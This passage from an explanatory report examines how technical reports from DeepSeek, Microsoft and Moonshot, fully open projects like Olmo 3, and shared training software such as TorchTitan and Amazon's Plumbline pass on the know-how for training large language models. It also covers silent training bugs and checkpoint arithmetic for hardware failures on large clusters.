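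If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck, and the other experts learn little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. The router picks the experts with the highest s + b, where s is the token's score for an expert and b is that expert's bias, then weights their outputs using s alone. After every training step, the software lowers b slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. DeepSeek kept only a small penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Most machine-learning engineers could program this quickly if given the formula and the size of the adjustment.

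Latent attention mainly reduces the memory needed to run the finished model. A language model normally stores many numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek-V3 stores a much shorter list and multiplies it by learned matrices to produce the keys and values. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, while ordinary attention with the same dimensions would store 32,768.

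DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic in FP8, which stores each number in eight bits, half as many as bfloat16. This saves memory and speeds up calculation. But FP8 can represent few distinct values, so scaling a whole matrix to fit one extreme number can round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek divided its matrices into small blocks and scaled each separately, so an extreme number affects only its own block. It also kept the most sensitive operations in more precise formats. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with bfloat16. DeepSeek describes its work as the first demonstration that FP8 training works on an extremely large model.

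DualPipe schedules the chips' work to reduce the time they spend waiting. DeepSeek placed successive layers on different groups of chips and passed small portions of each batch from one group to the next, which leaves some chips idle at the start and end of every step. The experts cause further delays, because tokens have to travel to the server that holds their expert and back. DualPipe feeds portions in from both ends of the sequence of chips. It also pairs one portion's forward calculation with another's backward calculation, which works out the corrections to the weights. The chips can then compute one while the network moves data for the other. This was particularly useful on DeepSeek's H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

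The company used 2,048 of these chips to train the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days, and pretraining took less than two months. Lengthening the context window took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and probably also the training of a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training.

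*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025) adds the reasons for many of these choices. DeepSeek designed the model around the limits of its hardware: memory, the cost of computing and the speed of text generation. The paper also covers the cluster's network and suggests changes to future chips. A team with different chips needs to know the reasons for DeepSeek's choices to judge which ones to keep.

DeepSeek also released some of its working code in 2025. DeepGEMM performs the matrix multiplications, DeepEP moves tokens between the chips that hold the experts, and 3FS is a file system for large clusters. These are among the hardest parts to write well from a description, but a team still needs a training framework to connect them.

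### The report as a recipe

The table rates three reports on seven things a competent team would need from them to train a similar model. One of the seven is ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. The first report covers DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a larger successor with 1.6 trillion weights. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights that Microsoft trained without distilling any other company's model. "Given" means that an engineer could act on the information without guessing.

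| What a team needs | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Given | Given | Given |
| Optimizer settings | Given | Partly given | At least partly given (two-page section) |
| Parallelism layout | Given | Partly given | At least partly given (six-page section) |
| Data sources and filters | Partly given (broad categories) | Partly given (broad categories) | At least partly given (nine pages and an appendix) |
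| Ablations | Partly given | Absent | Given |
| Failures | Partly given | Partly given | Partly given |
| Evaluation practice | Partly given | Partly given | At least partly given (three-page section) |

DeepSeek-V3's report is most detailed about training settings. It gives the learning rate for every stage of pretraining and the token counts at which the rate changes. It also specifies how DeepSeek divided the model among its chips, with the layers in 16 groups and the experts spread 64 ways across eight servers. A team with the same cluster could copy these settings directly.

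Data is the largest gap. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report covers the construction of its pretraining data in about one page out of nearly 50. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and code, added more languages and removed redundant text, but the report doesn't list the sources, their proportions or the rules for rejecting a document. A team that followed everything else exactly would still have to choose 14.8 trillion tokens on its own. Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 publish their data, though for smaller models.

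The ablations cover the parts that DeepSeek considered new: load balancing, FP8 and multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict further ahead than the next token. DeepSeek also reports one useful failure, in which a test model with 16 billion weights failed to train when some of the numbers in the backward calculation used coarser blocks. But the main run needed no rollbacks, so a newcomer can't learn from it how DeepSeek would have rescued a failing run.

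The evaluation sections name the public benchmarks and give many of the test conditions, but DeepSeek scores its base models with an internal framework. An outside team that gets a lower score may not know whether its model is worse or it ran the test differently.

### Whether reports are getting fuller

DeepSeek describes V4's new architecture in great detail and links to code that settles any ambiguity, but it is less precise about the training schedule than it was for V3. The batch grows from "a small size" to 94.4 million tokens, and the learning rate stays at its peak for "most of the training". The larger V4 model begins with a longer period of ordinary, dense attention than the smaller one, but DeepSeek doesn't specify how long. The sections on infrastructure and pretraining also omit cluster size, chip-hours and cost, all of which DeepSeek disclosed for V3.

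V4's report describes failures more fully, perhaps because there were more of them. The model has 2.4 times as many weights as V3, and DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens with a new optimizer and a new form of attention. This time the loss spiked repeatedly, and rolling back helped only temporarily. The engineers found that the spikes always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers and that the router seemed to make these values worse.

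DeepSeek gives two remedies. The first caps certain values inside the experts at 10. The second, called anticipatory routing, chooses each token's experts using a slightly older copy of the weights, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer change in lockstep. When the software detects a spike, it rolls training back a short way, turns on anticipatory routing for a while and returns to normal training. Training takes about 20 percent longer while anticipatory routing is on. The description omits how old the copy should be and how long to keep the method running, so another team would have to find both by trial.

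DeepSeek also acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works. Both are now public, so other teams can use them, but without a full explanation they can't predict when the remedies will stop working.

Microsoft AI discloses much more about how it chose its design. It tested changes on what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models that share the same proportions and range from 365 million active weights to more than 35 billion. At each size it compared the changed design with the current one. If the change still helped at larger sizes, it became part of the design for the next round.

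The results include options that Microsoft rejected. Its final model alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. Microsoft also tested a version with experts in every layer, one of them always active. To match that version, the chosen design would have needed 3 percent more computation but 18 percent less time on Microsoft's hardware. A reader could not have learned from the final architecture alone that Microsoft chose it for speed.

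Microsoft also explains why it used OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Its own tokenizers gave somewhat better results, but OpenAI's fitted more easily with Microsoft's existing tools. Without this explanation, someone copying the recipe might assume that OpenAI's tokenizer had performed best.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, is harder to rate because the evidence comes mostly from outside accounts of its 47-page report. The architecture is public. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a study by outside researchers, describes the released model's 93 layers in enough detail to identify a stored component that the software never uses. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, Moonshot has also released six engineering repositories under permissive licenses, including attention software, a library for communication between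 experts and a system for running agents in isolated virtual machines. Two of the six are demonstrations that the model wrote.

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot had not yet disclosed K3's data or training methods at launch, although the company credited improved "training and data recipes" with part of a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency. Unless the later report separates their contribution from the architecture's, a rival that copies the architecture can't know how much of that gain to expect.

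Disclosure in these reports has grown in some areas and shrunk in others. Descriptions of architecture are at least as full as in 2024, and more working code is available. DeepSeek has become less open about schedules and resources, while Microsoft's report goes well beyond DeepSeek-V3's on ablations and, judging by the space it gives the topic, on data. The comparison covers only a few companies that chose to publish, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

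The recipes are at least recent. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier on standard reasoning tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes K3 as scoring close to leading Western models on popular tests. A newcomer can therefore get most of the design of a nearly current model, though not its training data.

### Which methods other teams have adopted

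Disclosure lowers the barrier only if other teams can use what they read, and there is good evidence that they do. Kimi K3 uses a modified form of DeepSeek-V3's latent attention, according to another summary of its report, *Kimi K3*. Microsoft AI changed its model to work with DeepEP, a library that sends lists of numbers between chips. The library requires the length of these lists to be divisible by 512, so Microsoft AI reduced theirs from 3,328 to 3,072.

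DeepSeek has borrowed from its rivals too. V4 replaces the Adam-type optimizer for most of its weights with Muon, which adjusts each matrix as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. DeepSeek followed published work on scaling Muon up, including a way to rescale the updates so that a team can keep the learning rates it already uses. Moonshot had shown that the approach could work at large scale. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. (Moonshot's Kimi K2 is unrelated to the K2 models from Abu Dhabi.)

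DeepSeek left out one part of the method, a safeguard called QK-Clip that Moonshot had added to stop the scores inside the attention layers from growing too large. V4 didn't need it because its attention already normalizes the numbers that produce those scores. A team has to understand what a safeguard is for before it can safely leave it out, and the published explanation was apparently enough for DeepSeek to do so.

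People with no stake in published methods also test them. Microsoft AI compared DeepSeek's load-balancing method, an adjustable bias, with an older penalty and found that the two performed about equally well, as long as the penalty used counts of expert use pooled across all the chips. In DeepSeek's own earlier ablations, a penalty applied to a whole batch also did as well as the bias, and only a penalty applied to each text separately did worse. Reading both reports gives a newcomer clearer grounds than either one alone for concluding that pooling the counts matters more than the choice of method.

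Most of these adopters are large companies with experienced engineers, so their borrowing shows that written methods can be reused elsewhere, but not how much a beginner gains. If a report saves veterans and newcomers the same amount of work, both can build the model more cheaply, but the know-how barrier stays where it was. The K2 Team is perhaps a better guide to what a smaller group does. It halved its planned batch size after testing a figure close to DeepSeek-V3's. The published number gave the team a starting point, but the team still had to know that the number was worth checking and how to check it.

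### The search behind the recipe

Technical reports generally describe what worked and omit the search that found it. The DeepSeek-V3 report leaves out most of the failed experiments that led to the model, and much of the know-how may come from those failures.

Leaving out the alternatives a lab tried matters less to someone who only wants to reproduce the model, because the report's main benefit is that it lets readers skip the search for a working design. A team copying DeepSeek-V3 doesn't need to know which other forms of attention DeepSeek tried, as long as the published one works on the team's data and chips.

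The missing search matters much more to someone who wants to build a successor, because a successor requires changes. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefit of a new idea often shrinks as models get larger. It also found that the best way to balance experts could depend on whether the software drops tokens when an expert is full, a seemingly unrelated choice. DeepSeek-V4 has experts in every layer, which was slower for Microsoft. Each company's choice may be right for its own hardware, and a newcomer with different chips would have to run the comparison again.

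Anyone who can pay for the main run can afford such comparisons. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of active weights multiplied by the number of tokens. On that basis, testing one change on the six smallest models in Microsoft's ladder, at 150 tokens per active weight, would take about 1 percent of the computing for its 30-trillion-token main run. A hundred such tests would take about as much computing as the run itself. Experienced researchers presumably need fewer tests because they can better judge which ideas are worth trying, and newcomers can skip a test for each rejected option that a company publishes.

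Technical reports leave out some experimental results because nobody has run the experiments. DeepSeek says it kept many previously tested components and tricks in V4 to reduce risk, which left the architecture relatively complex. It says it plans to find out later which are essential. A newcomer can copy all of them and probably get a working model, but to make the model larger or move it to other chips, the newcomer will have to work out which ones can safely be changed.

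## Fully open projects and shared training software

Fully open projects give newcomers more information they can use than technical reports do. Engineers have also written some of what they know into shared training software.

### What Olmo 3 adds to a report

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in late 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues published the exact text they used at each stage, along with the larger pools they drew it from. The pretraining pool holds about 9 trillion cleaned tokens, so another team can make its own selection from it. The release also includes every intermediate checkpoint, the training logs, and the programs for cleaning the text, training the models and testing them.

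Pretraining the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. For midtraining, the team ran two jobs in parallel, each using 512 GPUs and 100 billion tokens of carefully chosen text with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and then merged the two models. This stage took about a day and a half, including the tests. Extending the context window from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000 took another day and another 100 billion tokens.

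Ai2 post-trained the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, in three steps. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, and the team tried four learning rates at once, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. Next it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A full set of these runs needed only about 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. Reinforcement learning then took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems. Ai2 later continued the best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The published cost of $2.75 million leaves out this extension, which would add about $226,000 at the same price per GPU-hour.

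Few newcomers would pay to repeat all of this, but the checkpoints let them repeat one part. A team could start from the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining and rerun midtraining with a different mixture of text. Ai2's midtraining cost about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the team changes nothing else, any clear difference from Ai2's result must come from the mixture. Someone who has only the final weights can't run this experiment, because those weights have already been through every later stage.

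Outsiders can also use the data to find out where an ability came from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes researchers who traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training text and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. A developer who wanted to strengthen that ability would then know what kind of text to look for.

The logs are perhaps even more useful to beginners, because they expose mistakes. A team that runs the first few hundred steps with Ai2's data and settings should get a loss curve very close to the published one. If it doesn't, something in its setup is probably wrong, and the team learns this after only a few hours of computing. Experienced teams can make the same comparison with their own earlier runs, which newcomers don't have.

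Ettinger and colleagues also explain how they made decisions cheaply. They developed the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the larger one. The trouble with small models is that they score no better than chance on hard mathematics and coding tests, so their scores can't show which of two data mixtures is better. The team therefore measured how much probability a small model gives to a correct answer that someone has already written:

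bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer) / (length of the answer in bytes).

This number can improve long before the model solves any problem. The team evaluated 25 small models from an earlier Ai2 project and 70 open-weight models from other developers to find out which tests give a usable signal at which model size. Deciding which small experiments to trust is a large part of a pretraining researcher's judgment, and in this case a public test suite now contains much of that judgment.

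The recipe helps less with post-training. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory is less developed there, especially for reinforcement learning, so they have to search for good settings again for each base model. A newcomer who changes the base model can reuse their search procedure, but not the settings it found.

### Ai2's releases in 2026

Olmo 3 has had no direct successor. Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a model with a more data-efficient architecture, in March 2026, but Ai2's news list shows no Olmo 4 as of late November. The institute's most important release for large-scale training this year was probably new software.

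Olmo 3 is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights, whereas most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Ai2's old software trained mixtures of experts inefficiently because it used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each chip stores a slice of the model, fetches the other slices when it needs them and then discards them. With a mixture of experts, the chips spend time fetching many weights that any one token hardly uses. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that training slowed as they added experts, even though the useful work per token barely changed.

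In their redesign, each chip keeps its part of the model in place, and the software sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. Tao and colleagues tested the speed of configurations with 12.9 billion to 1.2 trillion weights on up to 512 GPUs, but Ai2 has not released a finished model near the upper end of that range.

Tao and colleagues also describe what they tried and dropped, which technical reports usually leave out. For example, they tested two schemes for moving data between chips while the chips compute. DeepSeek had relied on this kind of overlap for V3, but the team found that it can slow the computation by more time than it saves. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because DeepSeek's H800 chips had unusually slow connections and Ai2 used newer B300 chips. A newcomer who had read only DeepSeek's report might have spent weeks building something that made training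 slower.

Many developers use a penalty to spread tokens evenly among experts. Tao and colleagues show that the router can learn to reduce this penalty while the imbalance gets worse, which they call Token Gerrymandering. An engineer who watched only the penalty would think the imbalance was shrinking. The evidence so far is a worked example and a single training run, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

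Five of the eleven authors, including the lead developer, did the work at Ai2 but have apparently since left. Their reasons for each design choice are still available to the software's next maintainers and to anyone outside Ai2.

On November 30, Ai2 released a set of much smaller models. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, all trained with the same recipe, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight GPUs, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such servers. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. A beginner can therefore practice predicting a larger run's score from smaller runs, and check the prediction, for the cost of a modest research project. Ai2 also published shorter experiments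 that compare architectures under matched conditions.

### Whether open projects record their failures

The largest model among the other projects that publish much of their process is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in June (NVIDIA, 2026). It has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Nvidia published the training recipe, "major portions" of the fine-tuning data, and the tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. It did most of the training arithmetic in a four-bit number format, half the width of the one DeepSeek used for V3, which makes the model an unusually advanced public example.

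The model card gives some reasons along with the results. For instance, Nvidia kept certain layers in more precise formats to keep training stable. But the card doesn't describe any failed runs, so readers can't learn from it what happened when those layers were less precise.

Marin, the open project whose loss spikes were described earlier, routinely publishes its failures. Its engineers open a public page for an experiment before they run it, so failed ideas leave as much of a record as successful ones.

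Swiss universities and their national supercomputing center built Apertus in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers published their data and code, and their report covers both the training recipe and engineering problems on the Swiss supercomputer.

Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook*, from October 2025, is closer to a teaching text. It follows the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and much of it explains why the team chose each option and what went wrong. About a trillion tokens into the run, the loss looked normal, but the model was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The engineers eventually found that the chips sharing each matrix had all started from the same random seed, so parts of the matrix that should have differed began as copies. They fixed the seed and restarted the run.

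Projects that fully document their training can still get different results. On the mathematics tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran on base models, Olmo 3 32B scored 61.9, Marin 32B 49.3 and Apertus 70B 39.7, though Apertus has more than twice as many weights as either of the others. The tests are Ai2's own, and Marin matched or slightly beat Olmo on some other groups of questions. Still, a newcomer choosing which project to copy would need to compare results as well as documentation.

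### How far below the frontier they are

The fully open projects are small by frontier standards. Olmo 3 32B took about a sixth as much computing as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, measured roughly by multiplying active weights by tokens. *K2-Horizon* has shown that a fully open project can reach 379 billion weights, well beyond Olmo's size, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than seven times as many. Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, by a departing member of the Olmo team, calls the team's models "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of similar size.

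Nemotron 3 Ultra is closer to the best open-weight models, though generally behind them. On a test of fixing real software faults, NVIDIA measured 70.7 percent for its model and 76.2 percent for GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. On a set of research-level physics problems, Nemotron scored 3.1 percent and DeepSeek-V4 scored 14.0 percent. Nemotron outscored both models on some tests of office work and following instructions.

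Olmo's post-training also depends on other companies' models. Nathan Lambert, then a member of the Olmo team, wrote in the release post on Interconnects that the Think and Instruct recipes were distilled from a variety of leading open and closed models. The team trained Olmo on pairs of better and worse answers, taking the better ones from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights and the worse ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The idea is that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, so even the better one doesn't have to be excellent.

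Distillation of this kind is a cheap way to catch up, but it is less useful for surpassing the best existing model. Ai2 also released RL-Zero, a version trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It gives outsiders an example that relies much less on other models' outputs, although the base model had already seen written-out reasoning during midtraining. Newcomers can therefore learn more from the fully open projects about pretraining and catching up than about advancing without a stronger model to copy.

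### How an expert's work becomes a setting

Shared software now does some jobs that used to require a specialist, such as splitting a model across chips.

Suppose that part of a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to each resulting number, and then multiplies by a second matrix B. If A and B are too large for one chip, an engineer can cut A into two sets of columns, A₁ and A₂, and cut B into the matching sets of rows, B₁ and B₂. Then

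f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂.

One chip computes the first term and another the second, and they exchange numbers only once, to add the results. Cutting A into rows instead would force the chips to communicate before they could apply f. Engineers have to work out how to split the calculation for every kind of layer, and again for the backward calculation. Mistakes are easy to make, and a bug in this kind of code wasted some of Meta's early work on OPT-175B.

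Nvidia's Megatron-Core library contains tested versions of these splits, along with others that spread layers, experts or long texts over many chips. TorchTitan, which the developers of PyTorch maintain, hides more of the details. The user states in a configuration file how many ways to split the model along each dimension, and the software determines which chip holds which piece and when the chips must communicate.

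The user still has to choose the numbers, but there are now simple rules for that too. A model trained entirely in 32-bit numbers needs about 16 gigabytes of memory per billion weights: 4 for the weights, 4 for the corrections and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. Foreman's lesson at Argonne National Laboratory recommends starting with a full copy of the model on every chip. If that doesn't fit, users should divide the stored numbers among the chips, as FSDP does, and split individual matrices only when a single layer is too big. Those splits should preferably stay within one server because they require constant communication.

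These rules would have led an engineer to use FSDP for many mixture-of-experts models, where Tao and colleagues found that it performed poorly. A beginner can start a training run by following the rules, but may not notice when they don't suit a new kind of model.

Megatron Bridge, another Nvidia library, handles the tedious work of converting published weights for use in Megatron. Developers usually publish weights in Hugging Face's format, while Megatron stores the same weights under different names and in different arrangements. Engineers once had to write a conversion program for each new model, but Megatron Bridge supplies these programs and ready-made training settings for many models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements from the library's checklist for new models: the converted model's output on one prompt must be compared with the original's, and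 a run that resumes from a checkpoint must stay within 1 percent of one that was never interrupted.

### What broke when AuroraGPT moved to TorchTitan

Argonne's AuroraGPT project shows how much work can remain even with good shared software. The project trains models for science on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues explain in *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (2026) that they began with Megatron-DeepSpeed because no other framework then offered what they needed on Intel hardware at that scale. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 7.77 trillion tokens, using 3,072 GPUs. By early 2026, TorchTitan had caught up, and the team's own version of Megatron-DeepSpeed was getting harder to maintain.

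The move eventually worked. After the same number of tokens, losses in the two frameworks differed by no more than about 0.02, within the usual variation between runs. But the team found two serious faults during the move, and in both cases the loss curve had looked reasonable.

The first came from a setting that stored the main copy of the weights in bfloat16. The weights that control the scale of signals inside the model start at exactly 1, where bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart. The optimizer's updates to these weights were only about 0.000016 per step, so every update was rounded away. The other weights did learn, because they started much closer to zero, where bfloat16 values are closer together.

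The loss therefore kept falling, but the model's score on an easy science test stayed near 27 percent, about what guessing would give, for more than 17,000 steps. Foreman and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the main copy in 32-bit numbers. A larger model with 20 billion weights, which had been stuck at the same score, then reached 44 percent within 800 steps.

The second fault made the software display the wrong loss, but the training itself was correct. An untrained model spreads its guesses roughly evenly over its vocabulary, here 256,128 tokens, so its first loss should be about ln(256,128), or 12.45. After an update to TorchTitan, the software printed 1.07 whenever the team split the model's matrices two ways. It had omitted a sum over 12 groups of chips, so the printed loss was one-twelfth of the true value. The team caught the error right away because it had the correct value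 from an earlier run.

The team keeps its own version of TorchTitan to support Intel chips, and Foreman counted 46 merges of outside changes over seven weeks. After each merge, the team runs 50 steps under fixed conditions and checks that the loss, the size of the corrections and the peak memory use exactly match those of the previous version. Any team could copy this procedure, but it takes staff time for as long as the project lasts. A team that stayed with standard Nvidia hardware might avoid much of this work.

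The team had trained models with 2 billion and 20 billion weights, but using much the same code did not prevent failures at 80 billion. All three optimizers it tried broke down within the first 14 steps, one after using about 6,100 node-hours. The optimizer that had looked safest in short trials failed first. Foreman blames the limited precision of bfloat16 at that width rather than bad tuning. The suggested remedy is to raise the learning rate more slowly and limit the size of the weight updates, but as of August the production run was still listed as a failure.

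### When the training is wrong but the loss looks right

Amazon's results with Plumbline, a system it uses to check training software before long runs, suggest that problems like AuroraGPT's frozen weights are not limited to one team or to unusual chips. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to test five recently released models on three open-source training frameworks, in 13 combinations. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the loss fell.

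Plumbline tests each part of training separately and compares it with a reference that doesn't come from the code under test. To test model loading, for example, it first fills every weight with an invalid value, so any weight the loading program skips will stand out. To test exporting, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, after which the exported weights should be identical to the original ones.

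The check on the training step itself is harder, because two correct programs can round numbers differently. Wen and colleagues run one step on the framework and one on the model developer's own implementation, and then compare the gradients (the raw corrections that the optimizer works from). If g is the framework's gradient for one component and g_ref is the reference, the error is

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖.

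A component fails if s exceeds four times the larger of two quantities: how much s varies between identical runs and how much it changes with numerical precision. In the cases examined, the error was at most 3.44 times that level where there was no known defect, and at least 4.35 times that level in failing steps with a known defect. The threshold separates the two groups only narrowly, so a subtler defect could pass.

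The problems fell into seven groups.

| What goes wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| The model trains on the wrong tokens | 12 | 11 |
| Layers fail when split, packed or run with other code | 14 | 6 |
| Failures depend on the length of the text | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates go missing or are wrong | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differs from its checkpoint | 5 | 5 |
| Conversion changes the weights or settings | 10 | 5 |
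| Jobs on several servers hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 |

The training loss can fall even when a model has been converted incorrectly. In one of the conversion faults, a framework loading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the 32 experts. The matrices were square, so they still fitted. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell steadily and the run passed Plumbline's own check for stable training. Someone who knew roughly where the loss should start would have seen the problem at once, but the curve would have looked healthy to anyone else.

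Other faults would be hard for even a veteran to spot. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the framework left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was never trained to stop. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, splitting the matrices eight ways gave one set of weights eight times the correct gradient. Wen and colleagues also found the same kind of fault as Argonne. With the weights stored in bfloat16, 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not.

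Argonne had described that problem publicly in June, but some frameworks' settings still did not account for it by the autumn. Unlike a published account, an automatic check protects people who have not read about the mistake or do not recognize that it applies to them.

Tests that compare one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Checks on stages such as data preparation, loading, saving and exporting found 23, and checks on the model's layers found the other six. Full training runs found 21 problems, only one of them silent. At least 16 silent problems were in runs that had passed as stable. Beginners usually start a run and watch the loss, which would have missed most of the silent problems.

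Resuming from a checkpoint shows how tight a check has to be. In one case, the software failed to restore the optimizer's step count, and the loss differed by up to 3.7 percent from that of an uninterrupted run. Megatron Bridge's 1 percent rule would catch this. But repeated normal runs differed by at most 0.02 percent, so a fault that moved the loss by half a percent would pass the rule despite being 25 times the largest normal difference.

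Teams that use popular software still need such checks. Wen and colleagues traced 27 of the 61 problems to other packages that the frameworks depend on, mostly Megatron-LM and the bridges that connect new models to it. In a separate classification, 28 of the 61 involved parts specific to a particular model, such as a new form of attention. Shared code has had the least use on new models, so it protects a team working on a recent design less than a team repeating an old one.

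Amazon plans to release Plumbline as open source, so it may become part of the shared software. A coding agent already runs the checks and searches for causes, while a person approves its plans and confirms each problem. The searches traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code responsible. An outside team could eventually get much of this protection by installing a program, although it is unknown how many silent faults remain after all the checks.

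Plumbline would be harder to use with stolen weights. It takes its references from the configuration, original checkpoint, conversation template and working model code that the developer officially released. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no suitable implementation existed yet, and Wen and colleagues could not judge whether its layers trained correctly. Someone who had stolen only the weights of a closed model would have the checkpoint but none of the rest. They could probably get the model running and use its output as a partial reference, but they could not use it to check whether the gradients were right when they trained the model further.

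## Keeping a training run alive on tens of thousands of accelerators

Even when the training software is correct, a run on a large cluster stops every few hours because equipment fails. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during a 54-day period of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for upgrades and changes of settings, and the other 419 were unexpected. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and automatic systems handled all but three of the stops without much help from engineers.

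A newcomer with the same chips but without those systems would lose much more time. Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much.

### Why one fault stops every chip

In synchronous training, machines work in lockstep, so when one drops out, the others are left waiting for corrections that never arrive. Aljbab and Barrak (2026) tested this in *FAILBENCH* by killing one process during training on eight older Nvidia GPUs. Training halted under all six synchronous ways of dividing the work that they tried.

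The surviving processes took about ten minutes to detect the failure. Aljbab and Barrak traced this delay to a default time limit in PyTorch. When they set the limit to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. They also found that the NCCL_TIMEOUT setting, despite its name, has no effect on this limit. An engineer who knows this can save most of those ten minutes after each failure by changing one argument. But a very short limit could kill a healthy job, since the first step after a restart can take several minutes on Meta's largest clusters.

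Some faults are easy to locate. When a chip dies, its memory has an error it can't correct, or a cable, switch or network card fails, a message usually identifies the machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies the unexpected interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU memory caused 23 percent of them, while faulty arithmetic in the GPUs and software bugs each caused 7 percent.

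Slow machines are harder to find because they produce no error and every other machine slows down with them. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 percent of large jobs had slow machines, and those jobs took about a third longer on average.

The most troublesome fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running. The other machines then add that number into their own weights. In Meta's job, this category, which includes other numerical errors, caused only 37 interruptions, all from seven servers, but engineers needed between several hours and several days to find the source each time.

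### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose that each accelerator, together with its share of the servers and network, stops the job once every m hours on average. A job on N accelerators then stops on average once every

M = m/N hours.

Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days (1,296 hours), so M ≈ 3.1 hours. Multiplying by 16,384 GPUs gives m ≈ 51,000 hours, or nearly six years. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would run for almost nine months between failures, so someone who has only worked with one server may never have had to deal with the problem.

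The value of m depends on much more than the type of chip. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At Llama 3's rate, the gap would be about 50 hours. Operators can also improve m. Llama 3 had about 3.8 unexpected stops per 1,000 servers per day, and the later job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3. Salpekar and colleagues say that faulty GPU arithmetic used to be the leading cause but became less common after Meta fixed specific failure modes and began aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips. A newcomer therefore has to measure m rather than look it up.

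After a stop, the job goes back to its last checkpoint and loses whatever it has done since, which is half a checkpoint interval on average. Let T be the interval, d the time that training pauses for each save, and R the time from the failure until training resumes. The share of time lost is roughly

L = d/T + T/(2M) + R/M.

Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −d/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so the best interval is

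T = √(2dM).

At that interval the first two terms are equal and add up to √(2d/M). Engineers call the formula for the interval the Young/Daly formula, and supercomputing centers used it long before anyone trained a language model.

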